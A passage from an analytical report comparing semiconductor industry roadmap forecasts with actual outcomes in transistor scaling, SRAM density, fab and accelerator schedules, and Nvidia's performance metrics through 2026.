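| 2013 | 1,546 | 1.66 | $26 |
| 2016 | 3,092 | 0.59 | $18 |

The chip has an area of 140 square millimeters in every row, so the cost of producing each square millimeter would have had to fall by more than 80 percent, though historically it had stayed about constant. The package alone could cost twice the affordable cost of the whole product. For 2016, the same edition lists 1,318 to 4,702 pins for this kind of processor at 0.36 to 0.79 cents each, or about $5 to $37 for the package.

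The committee knew it had a gap, and warned that slower growth in transistors per chip would put increasing pressure on designers to find savings elsewhere and that missed targets would slow cost reduction. But the cost row continued smoothly to 2016. It was also a product of the top-down incentive to keep historical trends going, and since it contained no information about cost, it could not reveal a stall.

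### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nm?

Processors actually did better than the engineers of 2001 expected for the next ten years, because manufacturers kept to two-year generations. The serious dispute began around the 28 nm process, which entered volume production in 2011 and 2012. The relationship at issue is

cost per transistor = cost per unit of area / transistors per unit of area

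If transistor density doubles while processing a given area becomes 40 percent more expensive, each transistor costs 30 percent less. If density rises only 40 percent, each transistor costs the same as before.

Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies calculated in 2014 that the cost of a logic gate would rise at 20 nm and again at 16 or 14 nm. A few months earlier, William Holt, who ran manufacturing technology at Intel, had told investors that Intel's cost per transistor was falling, because its transistors were shrinking fast enough to outweigh the rising cost of each square millimeter.

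These claims contradict each other less than they seem to, because they concern different factories. Companies that bought chips from TSMC or Samsung paid for double patterning at 20 nm and then for FinFETs at 16 or 14 nm, and gained little density in the second step. Intel combined its 14 nm FinFETs with a large increase in density. Intel also counted its own costs, while outside customers paid prices that included the manufacturer's profit. Neither side published enough detail for an outsider to check the totals.

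Later evidence supported Jones, at least for companies that use outside factories. In 2023 Milind Shah of Google presented figures in which the cost of a transistor had stayed roughly flat since 28 nm. If the 29 percent trend had continued from 2012 to 2023, a transistor would have become about 45 times cheaper. The exact year of the stall is uncertain because such estimates depend on confidential wafer prices and on how mature each process is, but even a large error in the prices would not explain a 45-fold gap.

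The roadmap's lithography chapters contained better warnings than its cost row. In 2005 the lithographers wrote that historical levels of cost control were becoming "increasingly difficult" to maintain, and they treated two masks as an option only if that was cheaper than the alternatives. By 2009 they had written that double patterning doubled the cost of a critical layer. If such layers made up half of lithography cost, and lithography made up 35 percent of the total, double patterning would raise the cost of a wafer by about 17 percent. With a full doubling of density, each transistor would still become about 41 percent cheaper, so double patterning alone could not have stopped the decline in cost per transistor. Stopping it would have taken several such increases or a generation with little gain in density, and the outside factories had both after 28 nm.

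## Late editions that announced an end to shrinking

The last edition of the ITRS, dated 2015 and published in July 2016, projected that transistor gates would stop getting shorter. Gate length in fast processors would fall from 24 nm in 2015 to 10 nm in 2021 and stay there until 2030. ITRS (2013) had also listed 10 nm for 2021, but it projected a further drop to 5 nm in 2028.

### Gate length from 2001 to the newest chips

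| Year | 2001 edition (nm) | 2013 edition (nm) | 2015 edition (nm) | Gates in shipped chips (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 32 | | | 35 |
| 2013 | 13 | 20 | | 26 |
| 2015 | 9 (for 2016) | 17 | 24 | 20 |
| 2019 | | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| 2025 | | 7 | 10 | About 15 |

The shipped figures are Intel's, except the last. That one is a rough estimate for the newest processes, because manufacturers now rarely publish gate lengths. Other companies had longer gates. In 2016 SemiWiki put the gates in "16 nm" and "14 nm" phone chips at about 34 nm.

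*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) projected that physical gate length would follow a two-year cycle until it reached 32 nm in 2005. Intel came close that year with 35 nm gates, but its next process, in 2007, kept the same gate length. Intel's gates had shrunk by about 14 percent a year from 2001 to 2005, while the leading gates shrank by only about 4 percent a year over the next 20 years.

Gate length had stalled about a decade before the roadmap announced that it would. The 2015 edition scheduled a final reduction from 24 to 10 nm in six years, again about 14 percent a year. The industry had not kept up that pace since 2005, and it did not do so this time. The experts correctly predicted a halt but expected it at a much shorter gate length.

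### What the simulations found

The transistor engineers had long calculated the entries in their tables with formulas. These were no longer adequate for gates near 10 nm, so for the 2013 edition the engineers turned to researchers at Purdue University, whose software simulates the quantum behavior of electrons. ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2013) reports that, in the new projections, the current through a switched-on transistor rose for only a few years and then dropped, which was "drastically different from the previous projections". Projected transistor speed improved by 4 percent a year at first and then levelled off.

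The edition's summary table continued the old trend even though one of its chapters contradicted it, as had happened with clock speed and power in 2001. The table showed transistor speed rising 2.8-fold by 2028, or about 7 percent a year, with a note that calibration was still under way. The engineers also cautioned that they could hope for an accuracy of only about ±20 percent over 15 years.

ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) gives the physical reasons for an end to shrinking. When the channel is shorter than 10 nm, electrons tunnel directly from source to drain even when the transistor is off. To keep leakage at a fixed level, engineers have to raise the threshold voltage, which reduces the charge in the channel and therefore the current when the transistor is on. In the 2013 simulations, the channel was 80 percent as long as the gate, so this problem begins at a gate length of about 12 nm.

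Fin width is another limit. A gate can control a short channel only if the silicon is thin, so engineers usually want a fin no wider than about two thirds of the gate length. A reader could have applied this rule to the 2013 table.

| Year | Gate length (nm) | Fin width (nm) | Fin width / gate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20 | 7.6 | 0.38 |
| 2017 | 14 | 6.8 | 0.49 |
| 2021 | 10 | 6.1 | 0.61 |
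| 2023 | 8 | 5.7 | 0.71 |
| 2028 | 5 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The ratio passes two thirds between 2021 and 2023, so the numbers in the 2013 edition already implied a halt at about 10 nm around 2021. The engineers had made the fins almost as thin as they thought possible, but the projected gate lengths kept shrinking.

Metal contacts also need space between neighboring gates. Narrower contacts have more resistance, and by 2015 resistance outside the channel was already reducing a transistor's current by 40 percent or more from its ideal value. The chapter is inconsistent on this point, because a passage carried over from 2013 still describes gates shrinking below 10 nm.

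None of these limits was absolute. Intel researchers later built working transistors with gates of 6 nm and silicon 1.5 nm thick, according to SemiWiki. The 2015 forecast was mainly economic. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) summarizes it as predicting that further shrinking would not be economically efficient after 2021. Each new generation required more patterning steps, and the simulations suggested that shortening the gate would no longer make the transistor faster.

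### Building upward

The experts of 2015 did not expect density to stall. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) notes that manufacturers would probably keep raising density by layering transistors vertically. The 2015 edition's plan began with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin wires or sheets of silicon. Manufacturers would then stand the transistors on end and finally build one layer of them on top of another. HPCwire quotes the executive summary's prediction that this would take density "beyond Moore's Law traditional trends".

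Flash memory, which keeps its data without power, was the encouraging precedent. In 2013 the surveyed experts expected flat flash cells to stop shrinking in 2018 at a half-pitch of 12 nm, partly because the cost was "approaching an unaffordable level", though the summary table showed them shrinking to 8 nm. Flat flash stopped at about 15 nm around 2016, so the experts foresaw the stall but dated it about two years too late. Stacking cells in layers then progressed faster than planned. The 2013 table listed 96 to 192 layers for 2025, and by then manufacturers were selling chips with more than 300.

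Flash makers can deposit many layers, drill holes through the whole stack and form the cells in every layer at once. Logic is much harder to stack, because each layer of transistors needs its own processing and wiring. An inverter is the simplest logic circuit, and at the end of 2024 Semiconductor Digest was reporting TSMC's first stacked inverter at a gate pitch of 48 nm as a conference demonstration.

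The dates for logic have slipped. IRDS's *More Moore White Paper* (2016) forecast that the change to gate-all-around transistors would begin after 2019, with upright transistors following in about 2021 and stacked circuits after 2024. Samsung introduced gate-all-around transistors in 2022. Lammers, reporting from the same conference in 2024, describes TSMC's version, called nanosheets, which replaced FinFETs in its 2 nm process. That process entered volume production in late 2025. Nobody mass-produces upright transistors for logic. The 2022 edition of the IRDS scheduled stacked logic for 2031, about seven years later than the 2016 forecast.

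The 2015 edition was therefore better at predicting when the old method would reach its limit than when its replacement would arrive, though the replacement's timing mattered more to anyone who cared about density.

### The 2024 statement

The IRDS white paper appeared in March 2017 and extended the warning from gate length to the spacing of transistors and wires. Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small blocks of equal height. A cell's width is measured in gate pitches (the distance from one gate to the next), and its height depends on the spacing and number of wires that have to fit. Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, quotes the roadmap's engineers as expecting gate pitch, wire pitch and cell height to keep shrinking until 2024, after which there would be "no room for contact placement". They expected the gate pitch to stop shrinking at 24 nm, with a gate of about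 12 nm and a contact of about 11 nm.

Those numbers don't fit a horizontal transistor. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* explains that the gate pitch is the sum of the gate length, the contact width and two insulating spacers. At a pitch of 24 nm, a 12 nm gate and an 11 nm contact leave 1 nm for both spacers, which is far too little. That pitch makes sense only for vertical transistors, whose gate length runs upward and so doesn't add to the pitch. The forecast of where shrinking would stop therefore depended on vertical transistors, which never reached production.

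TSMC's gate pitch, as measured by outsiders, was 57 nm in its 7 nm process (2018), 51 nm in its 5 nm process (2020) and 45 to 48 nm in the versions of its 3 nm process. Intel's first nanosheet process, 18A, entered production in 2025 with a pitch of 50 nm, the same as the process before it. Gate pitch had nearly stopped shrinking by about 2022, two years earlier than the white paper forecast and at twice the forecast size.

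Growth in overall density has slowed too. TSMC says a typical chip becomes about 15 percent denser in going from 3 nm to 2 nm, and the two processes entered production about three years apart. At that rate, density would take 15 years to double.

Later editions replaced the end of shrinking with a slow decline. The 2022 IRDS listed a gate pitch of 48 nm for that year and 38 nm for 2034, a decrease of 2 percent a year. Gate length was to reach 12 nm in 2028 and stay there, and the tightest wire pitch was to stop at 16 nm in the same year. In 2023 Gargini was more hopeful, expecting double exposure and EUV machines with a higher numerical aperture to support scaling beyond 2030. Better lithography can print tighter lines, but it does not make room for a contact between two gates, which was the problem the white paper had described.

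The 2017 statement should count as a successful forecast of a stall. Its date for gate pitch was right to within about two years, and density growth is now far below the old trend. But its predicted sizes were badly wrong, so a chip designer who relied on them would have expected transistors to be packed much more tightly before the stall began.

### SRAM, the stall inside the stall

SRAM is the fast memory on a processor chip that keeps data close to the circuits using it. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. The 2013 edition added a row for the area of this cell, with a note that each entry was 60 times the square of the logic half-pitch. The half-pitch for 2013 was 40 nm, which gives an area of 0.096 square micrometers.

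| Year | 2013 edition (square micrometers) | Cell in production |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 0.096 | 0.092 (Intel 22 nm) |
| 2015 | 0.061 | 0.050 (Intel 14 nm) |
| 2017 | 0.038 | 0.042 (TSMC 10 nm) |
| 2019 | 0.024 | 0.027 (TSMC 7 nm) |
| 2021 | 0.015 | 0.021 (TSMC 5 nm) |
| 2023 | 0.010 | 0.020–0.021 (TSMC 3 nm) |
| 2025 | 0.006 | 0.021 (Intel 18A) |

Although the row came from a simple formula, it was accurate to within about 20 percent through 2019. After that, the real cell barely shrank. TSMC's first 3 nm process reduced it by only 5 percent, and the cheaper version that followed went back to the 5 nm cell. By 2025 the cell in production was 3.5 times as large as the one in the table.

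The 2013 edition missed the SRAM stall completely because its formula tied cell size to the half-pitch, so one could not stall without the other. The 2015 edition described the main difficulty, which is that tiny transistors vary randomly in the voltage at which they switch, while a memory needs almost all of its millions of cells to work. But the same concern had appeared in 2013 beside a table row that showed cells continuing to shrink, and the text gave no date for a halt. The 2016 white paper's list of main findings mentioned SRAM only as something that magnetic memory might replace. Its general forecast that pitches would stop shrinking around 2024 implied that SRAM would stop too, but at a far smaller size than it actually did.

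Logic kept shrinking after SRAM stopped because designers had other ways to save space, such as building a logic transistor from fewer, taller fins. The densest memory cells couldn't use fewer fins because they already had only one for each transistor. *A 0.021 μm2 trigate SRAM Cell* describes a cell of today's size that researchers had made in the laboratory by 2011, at a gate pitch of 50 nm. Manufacturers took nine years to put that size into production and have hardly shrunk the cell since.

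At 2 nm, TSMC reported a density of about 38 megabits per square millimeter, roughly 12 percent more than at 3 nm. Some early press reports inferred that the cell had shrunk to 0.0175 square micrometers, but later conference figures gave a size of 0.021. The reported density is compatible with the larger cell, because 38 million cells of that size take up 80 percent of a square millimeter. The gain could therefore have come from the circuits around the cells.

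The effect on a whole chip depends on how much memory it holds. If logic and SRAM each take up half of a chip, and logic density rises by 60 percent while SRAM density stays the same, the area falls to 0.5 + 0.5/1.6, or 81 percent of the original. The chip's overall density rises by only 23 percent. AI accelerators and large processors hold a lot of SRAM, so a density figure based on logic alone overstates their gain in density.

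### Why the late calls were better

The 2015 edition made a forecast for five years ahead, and much of what it described was already happening. Gate length had been falling slowly since 2005. The 2013 edition noted that the half-pitch of processors had "leveled off at 40nm" from 2010 to 2013, though it scheduled an immediate return to three-year steps.

The Red Brick Wall of 2001 was also only a few years away and turned out to be a false alarm, so being close to the date can't be the whole explanation. An important difference was how much manufacturers stood to gain from getting past the obstacle. In 2001, a manufacturer who solved the leakage problem could expect faster, cheaper transistors. By 2015, simulations showed little extra speed, and outside factories had stopped seeing much reduction in cost per transistor, so engineers had less reason to look for a way around the limit.

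The simulations were also an improvement on the 2001 method, in which the engineers worked backward from a speed target and so could not have detected a slowdown. Simulations with the Purdue software showed one.

Having fewer competitors may also have made the industry's pace easier to predict. SemiWiki counts 19 companies developing leading-edge factories in 2001 and four in 2016, one of which, GlobalFoundries, gave up in 2018. With three companies left, the pace depended on a few investment decisions. But those companies shared little about their technical plans, which could be one reason the late editions got the sizes so wrong.

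### What the closing of the ITRS meant

The Semiconductor Industry Association ended its sponsorship with the 2015 edition. HPCwire quoted the association as saying that "ever-evolving research needs and technology challenges" called for new approaches. Because the roadmap closed with the same edition that announced the end of shrinking, the decision could be read as an admission that the industry could not keep advancing.

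The fall from 19 companies to four explains the closing at least as well. Three or four very large buyers don't need a shared timetable because they can deal with suppliers directly, as Intel, TSMC and Samsung did with ASML in 2012. The remaining companies also had more to lose by telling each other their plans.

The two explanations are hard to separate because both stem from the rising cost of each generation, which drove companies out and weakened the case for the next one. The end of the roadmap was therefore not independent evidence of a stall. It was also a poor guide to when density growth would end. Between 2015 and 2020, some of TSMC's best years for density growth, the company's SRAM cell shrank from about 0.07 to 0.021 square micrometers.

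### How much warning there was

The white paper of March 2017 came about five years before gate pitch nearly stopped shrinking. That was useful notice, since toolmakers need to deliver their first machines two years before volume production, but it was only a third of the 15 years that the tables covered. For gate length, the announcement came a decade after the slowdown. SRAM designers had no dated warning. In 2016, the latest table with a full row for the SRAM cell still projected more than three times the density that designers would have in 2025.

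## Chip, factory and accelerator schedules

TSMC has put its last two manufacturing processes into volume production in the years it promised, while Intel's Ohio factory is at least five years behind its first announced date. Chip makers have to announce dates early. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building capacity for it and raising output now takes five to seven years.

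The table compares each project's first promised date with the start of volume production. The dates come from the companies' own announcements, whose years are in the last column. The source for TSMC's October 2026 call is 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript.

| Project | Promised | Volume production | Main cause of the gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 10 nm | 2015 | 2019 | Technology | Intel, 2012 and 2019 |
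| Intel 4 | Second half of 2022 | September 2023 | Promise was for readiness | Intel, 2021 and 2023 |
| Intel 3 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2024 | Promise was for readiness | Intel, 2021 and 2024 |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | Dropped in 2024 | Strategy | Intel, 2021 and 2024 |
| Intel 18A | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Technology | Intel, 2021 and 2025 |
| TSMC 3 nm | Second half of 2022 | December 2022 | No gap | TSMC, 2020 and 2022 |
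| TSMC 2 nm | 2025 | Late 2025 | No gap | TSMC, 2022; 张 |
| TSMC A14 | 2028 | Due 2028 | No gap so far | TSMC, 2025; 张 |
| TSMC Arizona, first factory | 2024 | Late 2024 | No gap in the end | TSMC, 2020 and 2025 |
| TSMC Arizona, second factory | 2026 | Due third quarter of 2027 | Strategy and subsidy | TSMC, 2022; 张 |
| Intel Ohio | 2025 | Due 2030 or 2031 | Demand and money | Intel, 2022 and 2025 |
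| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Second half of 2024 | Operations due to begin in 2026 | Lack of customers | Samsung, 2021 and 2025 |
| Micron New York | Second half of the 2020s | Due 2030 | Permits and strategy | Micron, 2022 and 2025 |

### Punctual processes with smaller gains

Intel's 10 nm process is the clearest technical failure in the table. Intel tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in one generation, without EUV light, and too few of the chips worked. In 2012 Intel expected production in 2015. By 2015 the expected date had slipped to 2017, and by 2018 it had slipped to 2019. TSMC brought a process of similar density into volume production in 2018, so Intel's stall hardly affected customers who could buy from TSMC.

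In 2021 Intel promised five nodes in four years. The first, Intel 7, was an improved version of its 10 nm process under a new name. For Intel 4 and Intel 3, Intel promised that the process would be ready for manufacturing, and volume production followed about six months to a year later. Intel then skipped 20A, saying that 18A was going well enough to move its engineers there early, and bought the processors planned for 20A from outside suppliers. This was a reasonable way to save money, but it meant that nobody outside Intel saw whether 20A could be manufactured in volume. Intel treated the plan as complete when 18A reached production in late 2025, although customers had received products from only four of the five nodes.

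TSMC's dates look much better, although TSMC also decides for itself what counts as volume production. By its definition, its 2 nm process entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC and 张 report that the process brought in 3 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 percent in the third. A buyer who needs large numbers of chips should therefore expect them some quarters after the official start.

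The more important change is in the size of each step. TSMC says A14, the successor to 2 nm, will raise chip density by nearly 20 percent and either run 10 to 15 percent faster at the same power or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. With about three years between the two processes, density would take roughly 11 years to double. The power saving means 1.33 to 1.43 times as much work per unit of energy, or only 10 to 13 percent more a year.

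TSMC may be punctual partly because it attempts smaller gains at each step. Intel was four years late when it tried to almost triple density, and a 20 percent increase is much easier to schedule. Someone who checked only the dates would see no slowdown at TSMC, even though the company publishes the smaller gains.

### Why the factories are late

Factories are mostly late for different reasons. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, with production planned for 2024. In 2023 it postponed production to 2025, blaming a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, but production started in late 2024. The second factory was due in 2026. In early 2024 TSMC moved it to 2027 or 2028, and its chairman at the time linked the choice of technology there to the incentives the US government would offer. After demand for AI chips rose, TSMC brought the date forward to the third quarter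 of 2027.

When analysts asked in July 2026 about the timing of a further $100 billion for Arizona, Wei said the schedule "will depend on the market situation". Such factory dates indicate demand more than they forecast what engineers can do.

Intel postponed the groundbreaking for its Ohio factory in 2022 while Congress argued over subsidies. In 2025, Intel delayed the start of production there to 2030 or 2031 to match demand and save cash. Samsung had largely finished its factory building in Taylor, Texas, but lacked customers for it until Tesla placed a $16.5 billion order in July 2025.

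Intel's Ohio and Samsung's Taylor factories were delayed for lack of customers in the same years that TSMC could not build fast enough. Customers stayed away from Intel and Samsung partly because their processes had been late or had produced too many faulty chips. A technical problem can therefore lead to a lack of orders a few years later. Neither delay showed that advanced chips had stopped improving across the industry, but both left buyers more dependent on TSMC.

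Micron's New York factory will make memory, which AI accelerators need in large amounts. In 2022 Micron planned to begin construction in 2024 and raise output in the second half of the decade. It broke ground in January 2026, after a long environmental review, and gave priority to factories in Idaho that it could finish sooner. Construction started about two years late, but production in 2030 would still fall at the edge of the original target because that target spanned five years.

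Factory delays matter most when existing factories are full. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC's capacity for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished accelerator, was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. When capacity is that tight, any delay, even a slow permit, can temporarily hold back the supply of accelerators. Whether growth stays lower depends on whether the missing capacity can still be built, and permits and subsidies can usually be obtained eventually.

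### Nvidia's yearly roadmap

Nvidia designs accelerators that TSMC manufactures. In 2024 it committed itself to a new generation every year.

| Generation | Announced | Promised | First shipments | Volume shipments | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | March 2024 | Late 2024 | Late 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 | About one quarter |
| Blackwell Ultra | March 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Mid-2025 | August to October 2025 | None |
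| Rubin | June 2024 | 2026 | August 2026 | August to October 2026 | None against the promise |
| Rubin Ultra | March 2025 | Second half of 2027 | Due 2027 | | New rack reported for 2028 |
| Feynman | March 2025 | 2028 | Due 2028 | | None announced |

A design flaw delayed the increase in production of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by a quarter. In May 2024 Nvidia told investors that output would rise in the quarter ending that October. It then found that the flaw spoiled too many chips, changed one of the masks and moved the increase to the quarter ending in January 2025. Blackwell brought in $11 billion that quarter, so the delay did little lasting harm.

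Outsiders expected more trouble with Rubin. Network World (2026) reported in April that the research firm TrendForce had cut its forecast for Rubin's share of Nvidia's 2026 shipments from 29 to 22 percent. TrendForce blamed testing of a new type of memory, a change of networking parts, higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling. Wccftech later reported that Nvidia's change to the heat spreader, the lid that carries heat away from the chip, had delayed mass production.

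Nvidia nevertheless kept its promise. As shipments began in August, it forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for the quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that sales matched the forecast. The outsiders may still have been right about the heat spreader, because a promise of "2026" leaves room for a delay of a few months.

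The largest cloud companies had Rubin running in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell systems took (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). One likely reason is that Rubin uses Oberon, a rack design customers already knew from Blackwell.

Rubin Ultra was also supposed to move to a new rack, Kyber, which holds 144 accelerator packages, twice as many as Oberon, and links them closely enough to work almost as one machine. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Unveils Development On 'Kyber' Rack-Scale Generation* still gave the date as the second half of 2027 in late 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relays a report by the analyst firm SemiAnalysis that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months.

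The obstacle is the circuit board that replaces more than 20,000 cables in Kyber. It measures nearly a square meter and is made by pressing three 26-layer sections into a stack of 78 layers. Copper lines in such a board lose signal quality as the number of layers grows. Nvidia cancelled a stopgap that bolted two older racks together because, according to SemiAnalysis, its largest customers did not want to run two cabinets as a single unit.

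Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," but gave no details. In November, it again described the roadmap as on track, and Kerravala lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. These statements are consistent with SemiAnalysis if Rubin Ultra ships in 2027 in the old rack. The name and year would match the roadmap, so a list of product dates would not show that customers had to wait another year or so for the larger group of linked chips.

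The Kyber delay would still be weak evidence of a stall. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* notes that the delay gives AMD and Google, which have their own accelerators, a timing advantage. It also reports that analysts mostly read the fall in Asian suppliers' shares as profit-taking and saw no sign of slower AI spending.

### 800-volt power and optical links

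Two other technologies on Nvidia's roadmap slipped in 2026. The first is a switch from the usual 54 volts to 800 volts for the power fed to a rack. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a 600-kilowatt rack, the size Nvidia has planned for, needs about 11,000 amperes at 54 volts but 750 at 800 volts. Lower current allows thinner copper and reduces the energy lost as heat.

According to Coinlive, SemiAnalysis reported in June 2026 that large shipments of Nvidia's 800-volt equipment would not come until 2028. Part of the reason is that buyers are unenthusiastic. GMT8 Press' *The organization stated that the landing time of 800VDC and CPO will* (2026) relays that the biggest cloud providers were questioning the design, while 400-volt equipment remained on schedule for 2026.

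In a second forecast from the same month, *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026), TrendForce expected the first 800-volt power racks to be ready in the third quarter of 2026. This sounds more optimistic, but TrendForce also placed widespread use in 2028, after Rubin Ultra. The two firms were mostly describing different milestones, so a report of a first shipment would have been consistent with either forecast.

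Co-packaged optics is the other late technology. Electrical signals fade quickly in copper at high speed, so data centers use light for longer distances. The conversion to light now usually happens in a module plugged into the edge of a switch. Co-packaged optics moves the conversion next to the chip, which saves power and would let many racks act as one machine. In March, Nvidia introduced multi-rack versions of Rubin Ultra and Feynman that depend on co-packaged optics (SemiAnalysis, 2026).

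Three months later the same firm expected large-scale production only in 2028 or 2029. Coinlive cites poor yields when attaching the optical parts, difficulty combining them with the switch chip, and cost. Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that Nvidia executives remained optimistic, though shares in optical companies fell sharply. All of these articles rely on a single SemiAnalysis report, so their agreement is not independent evidence for the dates.

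The optics delay is a better candidate for a technical warning than the 800-volt delay, because engineers have not yet shown that they can make the optical parts reliably and cheaply. But builders have substitutes for both technologies. They can use 400 volts, and they can keep plug-in optical modules or place the optics near the package instead of inside it. As when EUV arrived late, the substitutes have drawbacks. They require more power and cabling for each unit of computing and limit accelerators to smaller tightly linked groups.

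### When the measure changes

Nvidia's published performance figures rise much faster than the 10 to 13 percent a year that TSMC expects from better transistors. Some of the difference comes from real improvements in design, and some from how Nvidia calculates the figures.

Accelerators multiply vast quantities of numbers, each of which can take up 16, 8 or 4 bits. Halving the bits lets a chip of about the same size do roughly twice as many operations per second, with less precision. The advertised speed doubles again if it assumes sparsity, where two of every four values in a model are zero and the hardware skips them. Developers have to prepare the model in that pattern, and most do not. Speed per GPU also depends on whether "one GPU" means a die (a single piece of silicon) or a package, which may contain several dies.

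The H100 of 2022 and the Blackwell accelerator of 2024 are a good example because TSMC made both with versions of the same process. Nvidia advertised 20 petaflops (20 million billion operations per second) for Blackwell and called this five times the performance of the previous generation. The figures below use Nvidia's specifications, which list power limits of 700 watts for the H100 and 1,200 watts for the liquid-cooled Blackwell.

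| Basis of comparison | H100 (petaflops) | Blackwell (petaflops) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, with sparsity | 4 at 8 bits | 20 at 4 bits | 5.0 |
| Without sparsity | 2 at 8 bits | 10 at 4 bits | 5.0 |
| Same precision, 8 bits, no sparsity | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| The same, per kilowatt | 2.8 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| The same, per die | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Cutting the number of bits contributed a factor of 2 to the fivefold gain. Putting two dies in each package contributed another factor of 2, but also increased power use. Sparsity doesn't affect the gain in the second row because Nvidia applied it to both chips. Comparing Blackwell's sparse figure with the H100's non-sparse figure would have shown a tenfold gain.

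The headline figure more than doubled each year over the roughly two years between the chips, while work per kilowatt at equal precision grew by about 21 percent a year. The second rate is more useful for a data center with a fixed power supply.

This comparison somewhat understates Blackwell's gains. Its memory delivers data 2.4 times as fast as the H100's, and memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does. Models that work just as well at 4 bits also get the full benefit of the lower precision. But lowering precision has a limit, as shortening pipeline stages to raise clock speeds did. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more remain before each number is a single bit.

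Rubin continues the pattern. For running models at 4 bits, Nvidia lists 50 petaflops, five times Blackwell's figure without sparsity. For training at 4 bits it lists 35 petaflops, 3.5 times Blackwell's figure. At 16 bits, Rubin's 4 petaflops is only 1.6 times Blackwell's 2.5. Someone citing a single number for "performance" could therefore report almost any gain between 1.6 and 5 times.

Nvidia has also changed how it counts GPUs. It called a Blackwell rack with 72 packages NVL72. In 2025 it began counting dies instead, so the Rubin rack, also with 72 packages, became NVL144. The company later changed the name back to NVL72, according to an NVIDIA editor's note. A chart based on these names would show the number of GPUs per rack doubling and then halving, even though the number of packages stayed the same.

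Nvidia has changed what the name NVL576 refers to. In 2025 it meant one Kyber rack with 144 packages of four dies each. By 2026 it meant eight racks with 72 packages each, joined by optical links. If a product called NVL576 ships, the name alone will therefore not show that Nvidia delivered what it announced in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has also cut Rubin Ultra from four dies per package to two because of manufacturing concerns. A Kyber rack with 144 of the smaller packages would hold 288 dies, half the number in the original plan. Wccftech expects Nvidia to make up the difference by mounting more packages on each board, so the computing power of a full system could still match the first announcement.

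### Forecasts that were too low

Suppliers can also underestimate growth, as the early semiconductor roadmaps did with line widths. TSMC has repeatedly raised the forecast it gives investors for its AI accelerator revenue. VectorShift summarizes the 2025 figures, Quartz (2026) covers the April 2026 call, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) covers the October call.

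| TSMC's call | Total revenue growth in 2026 | AI-accelerator revenue growth per year, 2024 to 2029 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | | Mid-40s percent | VectorShift |
| October 2025 | | A little above the mid-40s | VectorShift |
| January 2026 | About 30% | Mid-to-high 50s | Quartz, TSMC |
| April 2026 | Above 30% | No new figure | Quartz |
| July 2026 | Slightly above 40% | "Stronger" than January's figure | TSMC |
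| October 2026 | About 44% | "Probably" higher than January's figure | 张, EconoTimes |

Within a year, TSMC raised its forecast of annual growth from the mid-40s to the high 50s in percent, which increased its implied revenue for 2029 by about half. Growth of 45 percent a year multiplies revenue by 6.4 in five years, while 57 percent multiplies it by 9.5. TSMC now thinks even the higher forecast is too low.

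TSMC has reasons to be cautious. An unused factory is very expensive, whereas a company with too little capacity can at least sell everything it makes. Wei said in July that each customer describes its own needs honestly, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans aggressively. TSMC therefore discounts what customers tell it. It also checks whether their data centers are far enough along to use the chips, and by October it had sent teams to inspect sites in the United States.

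A forecast that is too low can cause shortages. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital spending from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, compared with the $53.6 billion that analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). But money spent in 2026 produces few chips that year. The additional 3 nm factory that TSMC announced in October for Tainan, Taiwan, will not begin production until the first half of 2028. If TSMC had expected higher demand two years earlier, packaging and advanced chips would probably have been less scarce in 2026.

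In November, Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year from 70 to about 75 percent, according to Kerravala. Shilov puts its commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. A schedule backed by that much money is more believable than a date alone, as the history of 450 mm wafers showed. However, the commitments do not ensure that the technology will work, and they would put Nvidia at serious financial risk if customers stopped buying.

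Revenue is also an imperfect measure of computing, since it rises with prices as well as with the number of chips. And a five-year average can hide a slowdown. If AI-accelerator revenue doubled in the first year and grew by 80 percent in the second, TSMC could average 57 percent over five years, and so meet its forecast, with growth of only 38 percent a year in the last three. Wei expects demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, but he told analysts in July that he was not sure whether there would be a dip along the way.

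## Announced data centers and what gets built

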